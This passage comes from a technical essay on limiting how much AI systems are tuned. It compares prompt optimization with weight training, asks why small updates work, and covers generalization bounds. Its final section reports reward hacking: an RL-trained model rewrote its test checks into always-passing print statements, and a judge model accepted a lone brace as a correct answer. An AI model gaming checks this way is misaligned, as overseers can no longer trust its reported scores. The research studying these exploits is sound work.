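The real differences between prompts were larger than the differences due to chance on IFBench, but smaller on AIME. With 30 AIME problems and two attempts at each, the standard error of a prompt's accuracy can be as high as 6.5 points. With that much noise, a prompt that is truly two points better than another will score lower about four times in ten.

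Adding problems reduces the effect of luck on the average score, but when Gao and colleagues added AIME problems, the real differences between prompts shrank even faster. A prompt that helps with one problem may hurt on another, and these effects cancel in the average. On IFBench, a prompt that worked for one question tended to work for the others, so adding questions did not obscure the real differences.

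Their remedy, also called p1, is to tune on very few problems, by default the two on which candidate prompts' results differ most. A prompt tuned on two AIME 2024 problems improved results on other reasoning tests and beat GEPA's prompt. The same prompt also improved the results of a 30-billion-weight model that was not used in the tuning.

GEPA therefore failed on AIME at least partly because its search missed a better prompt. This weakens the case that GRPO won on AIME 2025 because of a limit on what prompts can express. But the p1 experiments kept the answering model's weights frozen, so they can't show whether the better prompt would have closed the gap with GRPO.

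### Tuning both

Weight training also has a search problem on hard questions, because GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt in a group fails. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of six attempts has only a 6% chance of containing a success. If a better prompt raises the success rate to 30%, that chance becomes 88%.

Lu and colleagues used prompts to supply the missing successes. After each pass through the training problems, they used GEPA to evolve prompts for the problems that the model had solved at most once in six attempts. The model attempted these problems with the new prompts on the next pass. They then updated the weights as if the model had written its solutions in response to the question alone, so the finished model needs no special prompt. The update left out tokens whose probability changed too much when the prompt was removed, because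 training became unstable without this filter.

Qwen3-4B averaged 54.9 after GRPO with eight attempts per problem and 63.0 after joint training with the same number of rollouts. GRPO alone achieved 53% of the gain from joint training. More attempts did not match the benefit of better prompts, as GRPO averaged 54.8 with six attempts and 54.7 with twelve. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO achieved 72% of the joint gain with about a quarter fewer rollouts than joint training.

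The difference here can't come from what the methods can express. Both finished models differ from the original only in their weights, so GRPO could in principle have produced the same model. The quality of the prompt search also mattered. When a single round of reflection replaced GEPA, Qwen3-4B averaged 50.4, worse than GRPO alone.

Without a prompt-only score, we can't tell from these results how much performance a prompt-only cap gives up. The direct way to measure that is to tune the prompts well, then train the weights and see how much further the system improves. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization: Two Great Steps that Work Better Together* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) studied this combination, and Wahi cites it as support for tuning both. *Multi-module GRPO* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) combined prompt optimization with reinforcement learning for whole pipelines, and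 Agrawal's group used its code for their pipeline GRPO runs.

AIME 2025 allows a very rough estimate of how much of the gain prompts alone can capture, because two of the studies tested Qwen3-8B on it. GEPA alone added 4.7 points to a starting score of 27.3, and joint training added 19.6 points to a starting score of 22.1. By this estimate, prompts would capture about a quarter of the gain from joint training. The true share could be much higher, since GEPA had only 45 training problems and the joint run had 5,000, and the p1 results suggest that GEPA does not find the best prompts for this kind of problem. Running a stronger prompt optimizer on the same 5,000 problems, with the weights frozen, would give a proper measurement.

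## Why small updates can be enough, and what they cannot add

A prompt, a steering vector and a 13-parameter adapter work in different ways, yet each can keep most of the gain on some tasks. The usual explanation is elicitation, meaning that the pretrained model already has the skill and tuning only selects when and how the model uses it. Morris and colleagues suggest a version of this for their 13-parameter result, in which the weights already contain the knowledge the problems require and only the style has to change, for example towards longer answers.

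### What the elicitation account predicts

Description length makes the idea more exact. Behaviour that an untuned model already shows with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to specify, as with correct answers in reinforcement learning. If the behaviour is a general way of working, such as checking each step, the same few bits serve for every problem. New facts each need their own bits. A random six-digit product code takes about 20 bits, so 10,000 of them take about 200,000.

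Three predictions follow. Larger models should need smaller updates, because they start with more skills. Teaching a model new facts should require large updates. When a small update produces a large gain, the gain should come mostly from changes that can be described briefly, such as using a particular answer format, writing longer solutions or following a general strategy.

Earlier results support the first two predictions. TinyLoRA needed fewer parameters in larger models, possibly because each tuned parameter has more effect there. But RoBERTa-Base's intrinsic dimension also fell during pretraining, and model size can't explain that drop because it stayed fixed. As for new facts, adapters run out of capacity when they have to memorize documents. Testing the third prediction requires breaking a gain down into its components.

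### A few decisions in each solution

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3% and doubled its average response length. They then had the untuned model write the text, but used the tuned model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most probable next token. This happened at about 4% of positions, and accuracy reached 18.4%, or 90% of the gain from GRPO.

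Part of the gain came from the first word. The tuned model usually began with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues made the untuned model begin with that word and gave it no other help, accuracy rose to 13.2%. That word, which takes about 17 bits to specify, accounted for 35% of the gain. The word "To" had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The later choices are harder to summarize. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their benefit. Using the untuned model's most probable token at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7%. Sampling that favoured the untuned model's more likely responses helped a little on the easier MATH-500 problems but not consistently on AIME, so less random sampling doesn't fully explain the AIME gain.

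The 4% is the share of tokens borrowed from the tuned model, about 250 of the 6,217 in an average hybrid response. It does not measure the size of the update, because the whole tuned model had to run at every step to supply those tokens. Tuning changed few decisions, but the rule for making those decisions could still be long.

An update that changes few weights can still take many bits to describe. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, across seven algorithms and ten models. For a model with 8 billion weights, identifying which 5% changed takes about 2.3 billion bits if their positions follow no known pattern, not counting their new values. Runs with different seeds and training data changed overlapping sets of weights, so a code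 that used the overlap could need fewer bits.

Full fine-tuning also made nearly full-rank changes to almost every matrix, so no low-rank adapter could copy them exactly. Yet rank-1 adapters reached the same maths scores, so much of what full fine-tuning changes is probably unnecessary for those scores.

### Training on one problem

If tuning mainly brings out existing skills, a model shouldn't need many training problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

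Another of their problems asks what wind speed puts a given pressure on a sail. The untuned model could already do nearly all of it, and usually failed only to give the cube root in the same form as the stored answer, 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. The table gives average scores on six maths tests after training on this problem alone.

| Model | Untuned | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the gain |
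|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |

These scores are slightly inflated because Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the same six tests. The two Qwen2.5-Math models kept the largest shares of the full gain, as the elicitation account would suggest. But the DeepSeek model, which is based on the smaller of the two, kept the smallest share, so specialized maths pretraining doesn't ensure that training on one problem is enough. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model needs more examples to train stably. The Llama model's share means little because its full gain was only 2.3 points.

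Training on one problem limits the data but not how many weights can change. Even so, the finished update can in principle be described in about 17 bits to anyone who has the untuned model, the training program, its random seeds and the pool of 1,209 problems. Those bits identify which problem was used and which of about 100 checkpoints was chosen.

Much of the gain came from the model learning to finish its responses with a readable answer. Before tuning, the 1.5-billion-weight maths model put a final answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses, and about 40% ended in repetition. Wang's group then rewarded the model for any readable final answer, right or wrong. Training this way on the full set of problems produced 77% of the ordinary gain on MATH500, but only 15% on AIME 2024, which is a harder test.

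Correct answers also mattered less than one might expect. Training with wrong labels on 90% of the 1,209 problems still achieved 74% of the average gain from ordinary training. Training with no reward, only a term that encouraged varied output, raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps.

A prompt could produce much of the same gain without changing the weights. When Wang's group put the sail problem and a model-written solution in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's prompt, the model's average rose from 22.4 to 37.4, which is 74% of the gain from training on 1,209 problems. The smaller maths model got 43% of its training gain this way. The choice of example mattered a great deal, since four standard examples from Qwen's own evaluation code slightly lowered the larger model's average.

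*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one maths problem improved reasoning in subjects far from mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* (2025), however, found that one-example training worked only where the model was already strong at that type of task. We would expect this limit if such training mainly brings out skills the model already has.

### What GEPA added on MATH-500

Prompt optimization allows a more direct check because researchers can read the new prompt and compare the answers before and after. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested the prompt optimizer GEPA on two locally run reasoning models. On 250 MATH-500 problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt contained instructions to output only the boxed answer, keep exact values instead of decimals, and write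 multiple-choice letters in the answer key's style.

After GEPA tuning, 18 wrong answers became right and four right ones became wrong. In 12 of the 18 cases, the model had used up its 4,096 tokens without giving an answer before tuning. In the other six, it had given the right value in a form that the grader rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. Giummarra and colleagues found no case in which GEPA had corrected visibly wrong mathematics, though the 12 unfinished responses left no working to inspect. A higher token limit might have corrected some of those 12 without any tuning.

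The second model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved from 82.8% to 90.4%. Its prompt also contained many format rules, along with advice to avoid loops and exhaustive searches, but the group did not audit its answers in the same way. Server failures can't explain the gain, since one request timed out both before and after. Better reasoning may account for part of the gain.

GEPA improved neither model on HotpotQA, where the one-line starting prompt already did well. For Qwen, it returned the starting prompt unchanged. A short instruction can fix an unfinished or badly formatted answer, but it helps little once the model answers in the right form.

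### Problems the untuned model never solves

If tuning adds no skills, the untuned model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem once in every 256 attempts on average, a correct solution is only 8 bits away by the earlier formula.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, code and problems with images. The tuned models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untuned ones overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, an untuned 32-billion-parameter model led its tuned version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the tuned model solved almost no problems that the untuned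 one couldn't.

Lucky guesses could distort this comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the untuned model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, five of six problems had at least one sound solution. The pattern was the same for code, where guessing is nearly impossible because a program has to pass a set of tests.

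Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the model's pass@k above the untuned model's at every number of attempts, so it apparently added methods that the model lacked.

The strongest evidence that tuning can do more than elicit abilities a model already has comes from combining teaching with reinforcement learning. Problems just beyond a model's ability contribute least to GRPO, because every attempt tends to fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They trained the model on a few dozen worked solutions from a teacher model, then ran GRPO, and went through this cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5.

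The untuned models left 538 problems unsolved in total, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before. In some cases GRPO worked without a teacher. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the full method did. Cai and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves.

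However, the untuned models may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. Qwen3-8B's 12.2% on AIME 2025 is surprisingly low for 256 attempts. Agrawal's group measured 27.3% with single attempts by an untuned Qwen3-8B, and Zhang's group measured 20.8% with the base version. A restrictive prompt or response limit could explain the difference. If so, part of the improvement in pass@256 came from removing that obstacle, which is another case of eliciting an ability the model already had.

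Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model lacks a skill. Suppose a solution takes 20 decisions and the untuned model gets each right half the time. It will succeed about once in a million attempts. If tuning raises each probability to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. Whether that counts as a new skill is partly a matter of definition, since the untuned model could already make each decision correctly some of the time.

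For a cap, the practical question is whether a tiny update could produce such gains. The TinyLoRA results don't answer this, because Morris's group reported accuracy rather than success over hundreds of attempts. The teacher's worked solutions give a rough idea of how much information is involved. Cai's group used 60 to 103 of them per model. If each has 1,000 tokens and each token carries one bit, they contain roughly 60,000 to 100,000 bits, while 196 parameters of 16 bits hold about 3,100. Even a tenth of the teacher's information would not fit, though a rank-1 adapter would have ample room for all of it. Researchers could answer the question directly by repeating the training with adapters of increasing size and counting how many of the 226 problems each one solves.

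### Contamination

Much of the evidence for tiny updates comes from Qwen models, which may have seen similar or identical problems in pretraining. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results, citing work by Wu and colleagues (2025) on contaminated benchmarks. A model that has memorized an answer may need only a few bits of tuning to produce it reliably, but the tuning would then be eliciting a stored answer rather than a skill. Contamination would therefore make small updates look more powerful than they would be on a new task. It would also help untuned models catch up at large $k$.

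Some results are hard to explain by memorized answers alone. In the experiments by Zhang's group, reinforcement learning raised scores by 11.9 points on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and by 6.8 points on those from 2022 and 2023. If memorization explained the gains, they should have been larger on the older problems, which had longer to spread online, although the competition's difficulty also varies from year to year. *Mirage or Method?* also reports large gains from one-example training on some logic tasks, for both a Llama model and a Qwen model.

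Llama's small gains in the one-problem table fit either explanation, since its pretraining data may have included fewer of the test problems or it may be worse at mathematics. Until someone repeats these experiments with problems written after the models' pretraining, the shares of the gain measured on Qwen models and public maths tests are best treated as likely overestimates.

### Comparing a task with a cap

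A developer can estimate in advance whether a cap is likely to be expensive, by working out how much information the task requires that the model lacks:

1. Run the untuned system many times on a few dozen cases, with a clear prompt and enough tokens to finish. If sound solutions appear among the attempts, the system mostly needs direction. A 500-token instruction, or 500 to 1,500 bits, is a reasonable first estimate.
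2. Where the system still fails, add the facts or documents that a person would need. If it now succeeds, the added text contains what was missing. Count about one bit per token of ordinary prose, and $\log_2 N$ bits for an arbitrary choice among $N$ possibilities.
3. Add up everything the tuned system would have to store, counting shared information once, and compare the total with what the cap allows. Leave a wide margin, because training rarely fills all the available capacity.

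Suppose the archive pipeline already produces good answers in some of its repeated attempts, but often chooses poor search queries and omits the source of a claim. A page of advice could correct both problems, so even a cap of a few thousand bits should barely reduce the gains. Now suppose the company wants the model to recall 10,000 random six-digit product codes without searching for them. That takes about 200,000 bits, which is far more than a 196-parameter adapter can hold but well within the 5.5 million that a rank-1 adapter can.

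If a system still fails after many attempts with all the relevant text in its context, it probably lacks a skill, and nobody has a reliable way to count the bits in a skill. The form of the update also matters, as the digit-counting test of prefixes and adapters showed. So in these cases the developer has to tune the system under looser and looser caps and see where the score stops rising.

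## What a cap guarantees: scores that hold on fresh cases

An optimizer that tries many settings on the same cases tends to pick one that scored well partly by luck. Suppose a developer scores 1,000 versions of the archive pipeline on the same 100 questions. Every version has a true accuracy of 70%, and their mistakes are independent. The best version will probably score about 83%, and all 13 extra points are luck. This excess is a generalization gap, the difference between the score on the tuning cases and the expected score on fresh ones. A cap in bits limits the gap because it limits how many systems could score well by luck.

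### Counting the possible systems

Suppose a single system, chosen in advance, gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of $m$ independent cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its average score exceeds its expected score on fresh cases by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. With 1,000 cases and $t=0.1$, this bound is about two in a billion.

A cap of $b$ bits allows at most $2^b$ systems. The probability that at least one of them is this lucky can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most $2^b e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

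$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The bound covers every allowed system at once, so it holds for whichever one the optimizer picks and however it searched.

Thirteen 16-bit parameters take 208 bits. With the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K and $\delta=0.05$, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{208\times0.693+3.0}{15{,}000}}\approx0.099,$$

or about 10 percentage points. Choosing 4 of 100 demonstrations takes 22 bits, and 1,000 scoring cases also limit the gap to about 10 points, provided that the developer assembled the pool without using those cases. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million 16-bit parameters takes 48 million bits. With 7,500 cases, the formula gives a limit of about 4,700 points, which is useless because no score can be off by more than 100.

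The table turns the formula around to show how many cases a developer needs for a given guarantee, again with $\delta=0.05$.

| Tuned part | Bits | Cases for a 10-point gap | Cases for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 100 demonstrations | 22 | 910 | 3,600 |
| 13 parameters | 208 | 7,400 | 29,000 |
| 500-token instruction, 2 bits per token | 1,000 | 35,000 | 139,000 |
| 196 parameters | 3,136 | 109,000 | 435,000 |
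| Rank-1 adapter | 48 million | 1.7 billion | 6.7 billion |

Each extra bit requires about 35 more cases for a 10-point guarantee and 139 more for a 5-point one. *GEPA*'s prompt searches, which used 150 training questions on several tasks, had far too few cases for either guarantee.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves a similar rule for prompts in general. The number of cases needed to keep the gap small grows roughly in proportion to the maximum prompt length, and for some kinds of data no bound can be much tighter.

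A guarantee that a score will drop by at most 10 points on fresh cases may not be enough to show that tuning helped. With 13 tuned parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K's test problems. If it scored about the same on the training problems, the bound would guarantee only 81% on fresh ones, which is less than the 88.2% it may have scored before tuning.

Real gaps are usually much smaller than the bound. Two systems that differ by a few words give mostly the same answers, so they usually get lucky scores on the same cases. The proof does not account for this overlap. It adds up the systems' chances of a lucky score as if no two ever got one on the same cases.

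### Fewer bits for likelier settings

The basic formula treats every allowed system alike. A refinement assigns each system $h$ a probability $P(h)$ before anyone looks at the tuning cases, with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, give a short proof. Instead of dividing the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally, it gives each system the portion $P(h)\delta$. The earlier steps then lead to

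$$\text{gap}(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

A system with a probability of 1/1,024 now counts as 10 bits, its description length, even if the cap allows billions of others. This is the simplest case of a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The general version also covers systems drawn at random from a distribution.

A language model can supply the probabilities for prompts. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this on CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each category. Their search built the descriptions by repeatedly adding the token that most reduced the error on the training pictures. They then calculated one bound that treated all prompts of the same length alike and another that used the probabilities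 from LLaMA-7B, a language model that had no access to the pictures. The table gives error rates for the larger of their two CLIP models.

| Pictures | Training error | Test error | Bound, all prompts alike | Bound, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |

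For comparison, an earlier bound for a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 guaranteed only an error below 58.2%, unless the bound used part of the data to choose the probabilities.

Akinwande's group also replaced some of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. As the share of random labels grew, accuracy fell on both the training and test pictures, so the prompts could not memorize the wrong labels. The bound predicts this because no system can do better than chance on fresh random labels, so a system with a small guaranteed gap can't do much better than chance on random training labels either.

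However, a system can have a useless bound without having overfitted. With 20 training pictures per category, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal features had a bound of 259% but a test error of only 3.8%. The CIFAR-10 prompts had a tighter bound of 63.4% but a test error of 13.8%, so a developer who chose by the bound would have picked the less accurate classifier.

Prompt optimization normally uses small data sets, but Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, found that the earlier approach gave useless bounds with fewer than about 1,000 cases. They improved it by including the prompt's purpose in the language model's input before computing the prompt's probability. Their task was detecting hate speech in online comments, with at most 160 labelled comments used to score each prompt.

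Optimizing the bound itself produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", while optimizing accuracy alone produced a long question listing race, religion and other characteristics. The long prompt had the lower error on the tuning comments, 8.7% against 13.1%, but the higher error on fresh ones, 14.1% against 11.2%. Overfitting would produce this pattern, although this is only one comparison. Even the short prompt's error bound was 46.8%, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

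### Guarantees for tuned weights

Weights take more bits than prompts, so they must be heavily compressed to give useful bounds. Lotfi's group obtained the first useful bounds for pretrained language models by combining low-rank adapters with random subspaces. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights this way, rounded the trained numbers to a few values and compressed the result. The bound on the model's error in predicting the next token was 96.4%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. Low-rank adapters alone gave no useful bound on this error.

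The compression made the model much worse. It often wrote ungrammatical text, and its loss on new documents was 10.5 bits per token, compared with 4.4 for a normally trained GPT-2. A follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), counts individual tokens instead of whole documents as data points, so it has far more of them.

Fine-tuning needs less compression because most of the ability is already in the starting model. When Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 to recognize questions with the same meaning, the error bound was 35.3%. When they started from random weights, the bound was 71.7%, which is higher than the error rate from guessing.

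Reinforcement learning adds another source of luck because the model samples its answers at random. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang handle this by treating the random numbers behind each answer as part of the test case. The test case and the tuned system then determine the answer, so the usual proof applies. Averaging $n$ attempts per problem multiplies the basic bound by $1+1/\sqrt n$, which is 1.125 for the 64 attempts they used.

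Their method, Progressive RLVR, shrinks the tuned part in three stages:

1. Train a teacher, in this case Qwen3.5-4B with a rank-64 adapter, by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Train a student that has only a TinyLoRA adapter, the very small kind used in the 13-parameter experiments. The student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. It has 16 trained numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in total.
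3. Round every trained number to one of five values and compress the list.

The table gives the size of each finished adapter and the largest possible gap, calculated from the paper's formula with $\delta=0.05$. About 2 points of each gap come from estimating the training score on a sample of 4,096 problems.

| Task | Training problems | Bits | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
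| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untuned model's measured accuracy, so here the bounds prove that tuning helped. A standard rank-1 adapter on the same model gave no useful bound. Training the TinyLoRA adapter by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, gave bounds 15 points lower on average.

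The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, but this is a ratio of raw scores, and the share of the teacher's gain that a student keeps can be lower. In the task where the guaranteed accuracy was only 9 points above the untuned model's, the student's measured accuracy was about 17 to 20 points above the untuned model's. Distillation and rounding had lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points from the teacher's, so the student kept roughly 60% to 77% of the teacher's gain.

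Even smaller adapters can give useful guarantees with less data. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, tuned models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. On Llama-Guard-3-8B, one trained 2-bit number in each of the 32 layers takes only 64 bits. But each layer also needed its own 16-bit scale to turn the rounded value back into a weight, which added 512 bits. Sharing one scale across all layers reduced the total from 576 bits to 80. With 3,000 labelled answers, that would reduce the largest gap from 26 points to 10 by the basic formula.

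Lamb and colleagues also used a tighter inequality, which accounts for very low error rates varying less by chance than rates near 50%. For a judge with an 80-bit adapter and an error of 5% on 3,000 answers, the basic formula guarantees an error below about 15% on fresh answers, and the tighter one guarantees an error below about 11%. Across five judge models and four benchmarks, how tight the bounds were depended more on the complexity of the tuned part than on model size.

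### One number can hold a whole data set

A cap on the number of parameters guarantees nothing unless it also limits their precision. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) shows how a single parameter can reproduce any data set. For example, the values 5/8, 1/8 and 6/8 are 0.101, 0.001 and 0.110 in binary, and joining their digits gives 0.101001110. The first three digits give the first value. Multiplying the number by 8 and dropping the whole part leaves 0.001110, whose first three digits give the second value, and repeating the step gives the third.

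Boué also gives a smooth formula that does the same job:

$$f_\alpha(x)=\sin^2\!\big(2^{x\tau}\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\big),$$

where $x$ is a value's position in the list, $\tau$ is the number of bits per value and $\alpha$ is the only parameter. Different choices of $\alpha$ produce drawings of animals or a recording of a voice. The formula learns nothing from the data and can't predict the next value. Steven Piantadosi had already published a one-parameter equation of this kind, and Mother Jones' *How to Draw an Elephant Using Trigonometry* (2018) quotes his warning that some simple models can fit any data set.

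The digits of $\alpha$ still contain all the information. Storing 1,000 values at 8 bits each requires an $\alpha$ with about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits. An ordinary 16-bit parameter can't hold that much, but a pipeline setting that accepts text or a file of any length can.

Precision matters for ordinary parameters too. The bound that Aghajanyan and colleagues derived for random subspaces grows with $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the number of trained values and $m$ is the number of training examples. Their proof also includes the logarithm of the number of levels each value can take, but the final formula omits it as a constant. For RoBERTa-Large's 207 trained values and MRPC's 3,700 training examples, the basic formula limits the gap between scores on training and fresh cases to 79 points if each value has 32 bits, and to 20 points if each has 2 bits. The 20-point limit would be useful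 only if the model still worked after such coarse rounding.

### A large search can produce a small result

Only the finished system's description length counts towards the bound. Zhu, Alur and Kang distinguish this from the capacity used during the search. Progressive RLVR depends on the distinction, since the rank-64 teacher is far too large for a useful guarantee but its student is not.

The size of the search doesn't weaken the guarantee against overfitting, because the proof covers every student that any teacher could have produced. It does matter if the cap is meant to keep an outer optimizer from finding strategies that span a whole pipeline, the other purpose described at the start. A developer could train all the weights of the archive pipeline on helpfulness ratings and then distil the result into an adapter of 8,000 bits. Compression might remove some of what the large model had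 learned, but the students' high scores suggest that much of it would survive. A cap meant to prevent this would have to cover every model trained along the way, including those the developer later discards.

### Setting cases aside instead

A developer can get a guarantee without a cap by testing the finished system on cases that played no part in tuning. This involves only one system, so $b=0$, and 1,000 fresh cases limit the gap to 3.9 points for an adapter of any size. With 4,096 fresh problems and 64 attempts at each, the formula that Zhu, Alur and Kang give for independent test sets yields a limit of 2.4 points, much tighter than the 6 to 11 points for their compressed students. The same limit would apply to the more accurate teachers, so a developer with plenty of fresh cases does not have to give up accuracy to certify a single system.

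A cap is more useful when labelled cases are scarce, because the same cases can be used both for tuning and for establishing the guarantee. Lamb and colleagues gave this reason for their approach to safety judges.

A cap also helps when a developer keeps reusing the test cases. Picking the best of 1,000 finished systems on the same 1,000 cases adds 10 bits and raises the largest gap from 3.9 to 7.0 points. If each round of scores also guides the next round of changes, the count has to include every system the search could have produced, not only the ones tried, because different scores would have led to different systems. A cap limits that number in advance, so its guarantee holds for any number of rounds on the same cases. This makes a cap well suited to outer optimization, where a developer may retune a pipeline for months against one set of questions.

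### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the tuning cases to be independent draws from the same distribution as the fresh ones. If one employee asks the archive pipeline the same question in ten different ways, the ten cases supply little more evidence than one. If the company opens an office in another country, the new employees' questions may fall outside the guarantee. Skills also don't always transfer between tasks. When Zhu, Alur and Kang tested their database student on mathematics, its guaranteed accuracy was 4 points below the untuned model's measured accuracy.

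Everything outside the capped part must also be independent of the tuning cases. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may have been trained on some of their pictures, in which case the bounds may not formally hold. The same concern applies to Qwen3.5-4B, which may have been trained on public maths problems. The rest of the system must stay the same after tuning, so if the company replaces the language model behind its pipeline, it has to recalculate the guarantee.

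Finally, the bound applies only to the score the developer measured. If employees give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a small gap means other employees will probably do the same.

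## What a cap does not guarantee: honest scores and small changes in behaviour

A tuned score can overstate a system's quality because the system was lucky on the tuning cases, or because the proxy metric rewards answers that aren't good. Let $\hat S$ be the metric's score on the tuning cases, $\hat J$ its expected score on fresh cases, and $J$ the quality the developer actually wants, measured on the same scale. Then

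$$\hat S-J=(\hat S-\hat J)+(\hat J-J).$$

A cap in bits limits the generalization gap, $\hat S-\hat J$. The guarantee doesn't cover the proxy gap, $\hat J-J$, the amount by which the metric overrates the system on fresh cases.

### Exploits that work on every case

An exploit that works on every case has no generalization gap. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, deliberately produced such an exploit. They used reinforcement learning to train Phi-4-mini, a model with about 4 billion weights, on programming problems, and gave it permission to edit the function that tests its solutions. The prompt didn't suggest using that permission. After training, the model cheated in 99.9% of its attempts on a separate set of test problems, typically by replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. When the permission was removed, it solved only 1.2% of those problems, compared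 with 15.2% for a model trained without the permission. Almost all of its score on the test problems was therefore proxy gap.

Exploits can also be very short. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested language models that judge whether a maths answer matches the correct one. One judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a lone opening brace, "{", on 84.7% of 471 problems. A rule to always answer with one particular token takes about 17 bits. If a developer measured the same acceptance rate on 7,500 tuning problems under a 17-bit cap, the formula for the generalization gap would guarantee a score above 81% on fresh problems. The guarantee would be correct, because the judge would keep accepting the brace.

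Lyu's group also studied which exploit a model finds first. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight model to produce 14 known tricks at controlled rates, then trained it with GRPO against seven judges. For each trick, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs that led to exploitation, the trick with the highest product took over first.

This is discouraging for caps, because the tricks a model produces most often also take the fewest bits to describe. A trick that makes up 4% of responses takes less than 5 bits. Before the extra fine-tuning, 19 of the model's 174,760 responses matched one of the tricks, which corresponds to about 13 bits. But rarity did protect the model for a while, since the runs without the extra fine-tuning showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

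### Fewer possible systems

A cap does give one guarantee about the proxy gap. Call the gap of a system $g$, and suppose that every system in a set $A$ also belongs to a larger set $B$. As Wahi points out, the worst gap in $A$ can't exceed the worst gap in $B$:

$$\sup_{\pi\in A}g(\pi)\le\sup_{\pi\in B}g(\pi)\qquad\text{if }A\subseteq B.$$

Every system in $A$ is also in $B$, so the worst system in $A$ can't be worse than the worst in $B$. A rank-16 adapter can likewise produce every system a rank-8 adapter can, so lowering the rank from 16 to 8 can't make the worst possible exploit any worse.

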